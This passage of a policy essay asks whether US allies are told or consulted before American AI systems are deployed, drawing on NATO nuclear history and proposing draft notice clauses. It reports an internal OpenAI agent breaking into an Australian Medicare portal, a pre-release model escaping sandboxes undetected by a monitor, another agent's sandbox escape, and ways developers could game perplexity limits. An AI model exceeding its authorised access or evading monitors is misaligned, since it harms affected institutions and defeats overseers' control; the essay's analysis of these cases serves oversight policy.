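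## What allied governments are told before AI systems are released

Allies of the United States face a similar gap with powerful AI systems, which can affect them before anyone is obliged to consult them. The company that builds such a system, rather than the President, normally decides whether to deploy it, either internally or to outside users. An allied government therefore depends on the company and the US government for news. The company may tell nobody, or it may tell the US government, which then chooses whom else to tell.

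An American promise modelled on the Athens Guidelines would commit the United States to consult its allies before a company or federal agency deployed a powerful AI system. Three cases from 2026 show no sign of such a promise: a British test of an unreleased model, the discovery of weaknesses in encryption, and an AI agent's break-in at an Australian government website. These cases are fairly weak evidence that no promise exists, and they cannot rule out a secret one. Anyone who relied on NATO's communiqué of May 1962 would have wrongly concluded that the allies had no promise of consultation before nuclear use. In public, allies can point to a practice of voluntary testing and, in Europe, a law.

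### Testing by invitation

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests advanced AI models, sometimes before their developers release them. The developers include Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies.

Testing differs from both informing and consulting. A government that tests a model learns directly what it can do, without having to trust the developer's description. NATO's smaller members had no comparable way to check, since SACEUR would have been their main source on the battle that led him to request nuclear weapons. But the test is technical, and it doesn't oblige the developer to ask the government whether release is wise or to wait for its answer.

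The British institute's American counterpart, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to its announcement, it would get access to major new models before and after their public release, and it planned to work closely with the British institute to give the companies feedback on safety. Britain could therefore contribute to advice that reached a company before a release, but neither government gained the power to stop a release.

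Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows how valuable access to a model can be. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, Anthropic restricted the model to roughly 50 recipients. Logan Graham of Anthropic said its partners had used the model to find many thousands of serious software flaws within weeks, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did significantly better than earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks.

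So at least one allied government body could examine a model that was closed to the public. It is unclear whether any other ally had access. A ministry in Lisbon or Oslo may well have been running software with some of the same flaws, and without the model it had to wait for others to find and report them.

Britain's own access turned out to be insecure. On 9 September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. According to *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* (Oral, 2026), the model was also the company's most capable in cybersecurity and biology,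 and only selected American organisations could use it at first. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute, which would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

The companies' reasons are unclear. Anthropic may have thought a British test of Mythos 5.1 less necessary because nobody in Britain would be using the model. That would be a poor argument for a system that is good at attacking computers, since someone in America could use it to attack a British network as easily as an American one.

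The qualifier in the Athens Guidelines was loose, but a President who skipped consultation would still have had to claim that time or circumstances prevented it. If testing is purely voluntary, a developer that withholds a model from it breaks no promise and needs no excuse.

The institute had access again by the next version, Mythos 5.2. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presented findings from its tests before deployment. The institute had warned in May that AI systems might become harder to oversee. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving system were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

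One experiment measured how often a model could escape a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach, without setting off an alarm. The monitor could see the model's actions but not its written reasoning. A Chinese press summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the results for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the model's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of all runs in which the model refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complicated steps.

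This was useful testing. A government that knows a model can evade a simple monitor can tell its agencies to install a better one before they use the model. A worrying result might also persuade a developer to add safeguards or delay the release, particularly if the institute could publish it. But Anthropic still decided whether to release Mythos 5.2, and the institute would have been pressing a company that had shut it out only weeks or months before.

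Other allies learned less. The newest model in the sandbox experiment is identified only by the code name DERWENT, and its owner is not named, although 32% of its attempts succeeded without an alarm. British officials presumably know whose model it is, but their partners may not. The AI Security Institute did agree in May to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety in June. But research findings do not have to include the name of a company with an unreleased model, and a developer might stop cooperating if they did.

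### The European Union's right to notice

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act presumes such risk once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan training runs of that size well ahead, so the Commission might hear of a model months before its release.

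That trigger comes earlier than any the allies obtained for nuclear weapons, but the developer only has to give notice. It may use the notice to argue that its model poses no systemic risk after all, and it does not have to ask whether it should release the model.

The Commission has a separate power to request that a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and it can fine a developer that refuses. This is closer to a right of consent than anything else an American ally has. But the power is limited to the European market, much as Britain's veto covered bombers on its soil and not those based in Nebraska. A company could give up its European customers and release the model everywhere else, although losing such a large market would be expensive.

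The EU's AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, or systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An American agency that used an AI system for intelligence work would not have to notify the European Commission. A company that offered a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1, probably would not have to either. Companies that must give notice give it to the Commission rather than to each government, and Britain, Canada, Norway and Turkey belong to NATO but not to the EU.

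### Weaknesses in encryption

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. Both companies promptly told the US government and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The statement gives no exact date for the discoveries and mentions no allied government.

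The National Security Agency (NSA), the American intelligence agency that also helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, announced the discovery on 2 December. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms, and he said that questions about who had made the discovery were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

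The companies had consulted Washington, at least about disclosure, because they heard its views before they went public. Washington informed Britain, but Whitehouse did not describe the NSA asking what the British thought it should publish, which would have counted as consulting. He also did not say when he heard the news, so it is hard to tell whether a British opinion could have arrived in time to matter.

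There was good reason to tell few people, because anyone who learned which algorithms were weak would know where to look for an attack, and every additional government brings more people who might let it slip. A President could honestly have called that risk a "circumstance". But the allies depend on much the same encryption and need time to replace it with post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the American standards for these newer methods.

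The two companies, which knew most about the weaknesses, moved their switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain's timetable still gives its highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse insisted that this deadline was mandatory, but he saw no immediate threat and his agency did not revise it. An outsider cannot tell whether the difference only reflects how much harder it is to convert a country than a company, or whether people who had seen the details were more worried than people who had heard a summary.

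An ally without a classified channel would have had to rely on confusing public statements. On 30 November Anthropic had published a different attack, a theoretical one on the newer methods themselves, and it was unclear whether the NSA's warning referred to it until Whitehouse spoke a day later. The office of Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said it agreed with the NSA's assessment of the risk (The News International, *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat*, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how American officials and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm fears, after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

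### The Medicare breach

Australia, another treaty ally of the United States, waited much longer to learn of a breach of its own computers. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, was researching medical spending. It lacked the safeguards usually built into the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

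News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, so the company may not have known about it for up to 54 of those days. It then waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. It sent an email at 2.42 am on 10 September to an address for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The last nine days passed within the Australian government. The agency that runs Medicare's systems spent part of that time checking that the weakness was real, and Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the bodies that were not told in the meantime.

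Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to tell his government about a breach. Once government staff knew, they also worried that the company might announce the breach before they were ready. The Belgian ambassador to NATO had a similar problem before Kennedy's speech on Cuba, although Kennedy had sent someone to tell him first.

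OpenAI only informed Australia, and did so 83 days late. It was reporting an accident, so there was no decision left for Australia to give a view on. Testing before release would probably not have helped, because the agent was working inside the company and was not about to be released to customers. The encryption weaknesses also came from unreleased models. An ally that hears about AI systems only when a company is about to release them will miss whatever those systems do before then.

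On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes as a response to the breach. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not "rapidly" report cybersecurity incidents. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027. If parliament passes it, a developer with business to lose in Australia could no longer withhold a model from Australian testers as freely as Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from British ones. The powers described in November do not include approving a release, and faster reporting would not have helped much in September if OpenAI had sent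 its notice to the same inbox.

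## How a promise to consult before deploying AI could be worded

Several writers have proposed giving allies a place in American AI projects, but most have not used NATO's nuclear consultation as a model. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) starts from Intelsat, the organisation that governments founded to own a global satellite system. Forethought notes that earlier scholars often chose the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. When this literature draws on nuclear history, it mainly uses arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, covers work by the research organisation RAND on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and on the Baruch Plan, a failed American scheme to put atomic energy under international control.

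### What existing proposals offer allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, comes closest to the Athens arrangement. He imagines the United States, its allies and the leading companies building advanced AI together, somewhat like the F-35 fighter programme. He considers decisions by consensus, by one vote per state, and by votes weighted according to contributions. Each could end in gridlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he expects Washington to decide and the others to be "notified or consulted". Stikker's search for a voting rule ended with a similar arrangement. Belfield's phrase also leaves open whether allies would give their views before a decision or only be told about it afterwards.

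Forethought's plan would give allies more say. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and eight other founding members would share 15%. Deploying a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so any four of the nine founders could block it.

The draft treaty attached to the plan omits the agreement of the founding members, which could let Washington deploy a model alone. Outside buyers may purchase a further 23% of the shares, but companies that buy them get no vote. If companies bought them all and the count left out shares without votes, Washington would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, which would be enough. Forethought presents the plan as work in progress, so the omission may be an oversight.

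Other proposals focus less on what allies would be told before a deployment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides "a forum for consultation and cooperation", but its Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. This might remind allies of the 1973 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to consult each other. Forethought proposes in a newsletter post that middle powers, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, secure access to American models on equal commercial terms. That access would be valuable, but it would come after the decision to release a model.

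*A Nuclear Veto?* (2025), an article on NATO's procedures, concludes that during the Cold War the conflict between timely release and allied consultation was "obfuscated rather than resolved". An AI agreement that copied the Athens wording would probably hide the same conflict without resolving it.

### Two draft clauses

Neither of the clauses below comes from a government or from these proposals. Both are hypothetical, and the judgments about how they would work are inferences from the nuclear record. The Athens-style clause is short:

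> The United States will consult its allies before the deployment of a powerful AI system, time and circumstances permitting.

The 30-day clause tries to settle in advance what the Athens wording left to the President:

> 1. The United States will notify its allies at least 30 days before an American company or federal agency first uses an AI model that meets any of the capability tests in the annex. First use includes use inside the developer's own organisation and any trial that connects the model to the internet.
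> 2. The notice will include the model's test results, a description of its safeguards, and its planned users and uses. The United States may withhold technical details that would help others build the model, but it will list what it withholds.
> 3. The United States will hear the allies' views during the 30 days and answer written objections in writing. Deployment may go ahead after the 30 days, whether or not every ally has replied.
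> 4. The United States may shorten the notice only if waiting would probably cause serious harm that the deployment would prevent. A competitor's progress is not in itself such a harm. The United States will still notify its allies before the deployment begins.
> 5. Within 14 days of shortening the notice, the United States will explain in writing what the emergency was, who judged it to be one, and why the allies could not have had more time.

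Under both clauses, Washington decides whether the exception applies, and nobody has a veto. The 30-day clause limits what Washington may consider and leaves a document that allies can compare with the dates. The fixed end date also addresses the old American fear of paralysis, since an ally cannot stop a deployment by staying silent.

A real text would have to name the allies to be consulted. Australia and Japan do not belong to NATO, so a promise to the North Atlantic Council would leave them out, even though an American AI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

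### Which models should trigger the promise

The annex would be the hardest part to write. A government in a hurry to deploy a model could claim that only later models count as "powerful". The Athens-style clause avoids this problem.

A promise could take its triggers from a proposal that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the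 limit. They also did not propose consulting allies, but a promise could require notice before a developer passed one of their limits.

Their suggested measure is perplexity, which records how badly a model predicts text. If a passage has N words, and the model gave the i-th word a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

(Models predict fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

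OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed shared limits based partly on this measure a week before Altman and Brockman's statement, and had published OpenAI's scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, is that developers could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model.

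For example, a developer could train a model to reserve a tenth of its probability for a made-up word. The probability of every real word would fall by a tenth, so a perplexity of 8 would rise to about 8.9. The developer could then ignore the made-up word whenever it used the model, which would perform as well as before. An inspector would catch this crude trick, but subtler changes to the training might be harder to spot.

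Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure, but they consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a definite number.

Kaplan's other two objections concern reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives feedback. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns at this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Such a limit might also push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in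 unintended ways.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov roughly estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75% as fast) as it did among the best such models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a trigger based on perplexity alone could miss a good deal of progress.

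These objections are stronger against a limit than against a trigger for consultation. A company has less to gain from cheating on a trigger that requires a month's notice than on a limit that stops its work. The annex can also list several tests and require notice when a model meets any of them. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company that disguised its loss would then have to disguise the other results too.

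Training compute could be a further test. Belfield points out that governments adopted it because a developer knows the size of a training run beforehand, while governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. A long list of tests would cause more false alarms, and allied officials who receive a notice every fortnight may stop reading the notices carefully.

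### A planned release

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and plans to sell it from 1 March. Lack of time would be a very weak excuse for not consulting, because the company chose the date. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute, but METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had access to the model for ten business days before its release. Anthropic therefore had at least two weeks, which was long enough to hear from a government.

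Under the Athens-style clause, Washington would have to rely on "circumstances" to justify not consulting its allies. It could say that the company's plans were commercially sensitive or that an early leak would help competitors. Both claims might be true, and an ally could not disprove either. Washington could also telephone the allies on 28 February and say it had consulted them.

Under the 30-day clause, the allies would have to be told by 30 January, which would give them time for an exercise like METR's and about two weeks to discuss the results. But METR called its assessment preliminary and relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. Most allied governments would depend on such material even more, particularly since the clause does not give them the right to use the model.

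Allies' views could still make a practical difference. If the model was unusually good at finding software flaws, an ally might ask the company to give early access to the people who maintain that country's hospital and power systems. The company might well agree if asked a month before release, but a request on release day would come too late.

### A rival's sudden advance

Now suppose that in the middle of January a Chinese company releases a better model, and the American company wants to move its own release up to the following week. There is less time to consult, but only because the American company has decided to hurry. A Soviet missile would have arrived whether or not the President was ready, while this deadline depends on a judgment about how much harm a delay would do.

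The Athens-style clause would hardly restrain Washington. Washington could cite competition with China as a "circumstance" that rules out consultation, just as naturally as it could cite the need for surprise in the Cold War, and that competition never goes away. A government that accepted this reason once would have trouble explaining why it did not apply to later releases.

Under the 30-day clause, a competitor's progress would not justify an early release. The clause would allow one if, for example, criminals were using the Chinese model to break into hospital networks and the American model could find and repair the weaknesses. The exception would cover only the deployment that prevented the harm. The company could give the model immediately to the people defending those networks, much as Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 recipients, and wait a month before selling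 it to everyone else.

A President who believed that waiting 30 days would lose America its lead might still break the promise, or argue that falling behind China was itself a serious harm. The written explanation would let the allies criticize that argument but would not stop the President from making it. The promise could therefore allow a shorter period, perhaps seven days, when a rival had made a large advance, because the allies would benefit more from a short period that Washington observed than from a longer one that it abandoned the first time it faced a close race.

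### A system used only inside the company

In the last case, the company doesn't plan to sell the model but uses it for its own research, including designing a successor. There are no customers waiting and no launch date, so the company has plenty of time to consult. But the Athens-style clause may never apply, because the company could say it hasn't deployed anything. If the clause did apply, the company could cite secrecy as a reason not to consult even more easily than for a public release, since it may regard the model's existence as its most valuable secret.

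The 30-day clause therefore covers internal use. It also covers trials with internet access, because OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal while working inside the company. If the clause had exempted all testing, the company and Washington could have argued over whether that agent was being tested or doing a job while Australia waited for an answer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The 30-day clause would roughly double that wait, but a pause helps allies only if someone tells them it has begun.

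The promise would need to define first use carefully, because engineers try out a model while they are still training it, and nobody could give 30 days' notice of every trial. A workable definition would need to name an event that appears in the company's own records, such as the first time the model receives a task that is not a test or can reach an outside network.

### Leaks, delay and private companies

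American officials would have good reason to worry about leaks. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, and Forethought accepts that more participants could make a project harder to secure. But Belfield adds that several of the other atomic spies were American. The United States also already shares highly sensitive intelligence with its allies.

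The allies also do not need the most dangerous information, such as the model itself or the method of building it. To give an opinion on a release, they need to know what the model can do and who will have it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful precedent. Anthropic gave METR extensive access. In the published version, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. Allied officials could likewise read a good deal of material and publish little of it.

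That reply is weaker when the test result itself is dangerous, as with the encryption weaknesses. The 30-day clause would let Washington leave the details out of the notice, but disclosing that it had withheld something about encryption would already reveal a lot.

There is evidence for and against the objection about delay. OpenAI says, in a statement Constantin quotes, that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" after an agent escaped from its sandbox. Anthropic has put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Both companies evidently thought a delay of some weeks was worthwhile.

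They chose those delays themselves, however, whereas a notice rule would apply to every American developer and to no Chinese one. Still, the notice period can overlap with work the company has to do anyway. If the company notifies the allies on the day a two-week outside test begins, the clause adds at most 16 days. If it notifies them when it sets the release date, the clause may add no delay. The burden would be greatest for companies that issue a new version every few months, so the annex should exempt small updates.

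The third objection is that Washington cannot promise what a private company will do. At Athens, the President controlled the weapons his promise covered. Belfield expects the government to rely mainly on the Defense Production Act, which is designed primarily to make companies fill government orders first. It does not obviously let a President order a company to keep a finished model off the market for a month. The United States may therefore lack the power to keep the promise in the first line of the 30-day clause, as worded above.

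This is the most serious of the three objections, and the wording should change to meet it. The President can promise 30 days' notice for systems that federal agencies deploy. For private companies, he can promise to pass on news of a planned deployment within, say, two days of learning about it, and to ask Congress for a law that requires developers to give notice. Belfield describes how such a law might expand, first requiring developers to give notice before large training runs, then to share safety tests, and finally to get a regulator's permission before release. Until Congress acted, the promise would depend on what companies chose to tell the government. That gap is as large as any in "time and circumstances permitting", and the text should make it clear.

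### Chips, data centres and electricity

AI companies need resources that America's allies have, as American forces in Europe needed bases and crews. The Dutch company ASML supplies essential equipment for making advanced chips, and TSMC makes many of those chips in Taiwan. Firms in Japan and South Korea supply other parts of the chip supply chain. Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap and plentiful electricity. Belfield argues that these resources give allies leverage, because withholding them would slow a purely American project in its competition with China.

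Control over the supply of chips gives an ally less power to block an AI deployment than a key to a missile gives it to block a launch. Once a chip is in a data centre in Texas, it works regardless of what the Dutch government thinks of the model running on it. An export ban would affect models that companies hoped to train a year or two later, and it would hurt the ally's own industry immediately.

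The threat is also too drastic for most disputes. No government would cut off chip supplies just because it had received ten days' notice instead of 30. Belfield doubts that East Asian allies could defy a country they rely on for protection against China. The newsletter post argues that middle powers need a credible option of selling to China instead, but concedes that this is well outside what politicians would now consider. Control of the supply chain may therefore help allies obtain a promise, but it would do little to help them enforce it.

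A data centre on allied soil is closer to a nuclear base, because the host government could cut off the power. But the company could then run the same model elsewhere, just as the United States could move its bombers out of Britain. Forethought's plan tries to address this by dividing the encrypted model among the founding members and giving each member's leaders access to kill switches for the data centres. Such a switch would give an ally a veto, which Washington would presumably resist for many of the reasons it resisted a nuclear veto.

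As a more modest step, a host government could require 30 days' notice in its contract with a company that wants land, permits and electricity for a data centre. The requirement would cover any model that meets the capability tests and will run there, but not a model that runs only in America. It would bind the company directly, so the host would not depend on Washington's power over private firms. The company might accept because, as the newsletter post argues, data centres abroad would strengthen its position in disputes with the US government.

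Allies with little to offer would still need the general promise. Forethought recommends that they form a coalition before they negotiate, which would let a country without chips or data centres benefit from the bargaining power of one that has them. The countries with something to withhold have also changed since the Cold War. Norway, which had no missile key, now has electricity that AI companies want. The newsletter post warns that such leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead, so allies that want a firm clause have reason to ask for it while the companies are still looking for places to build.
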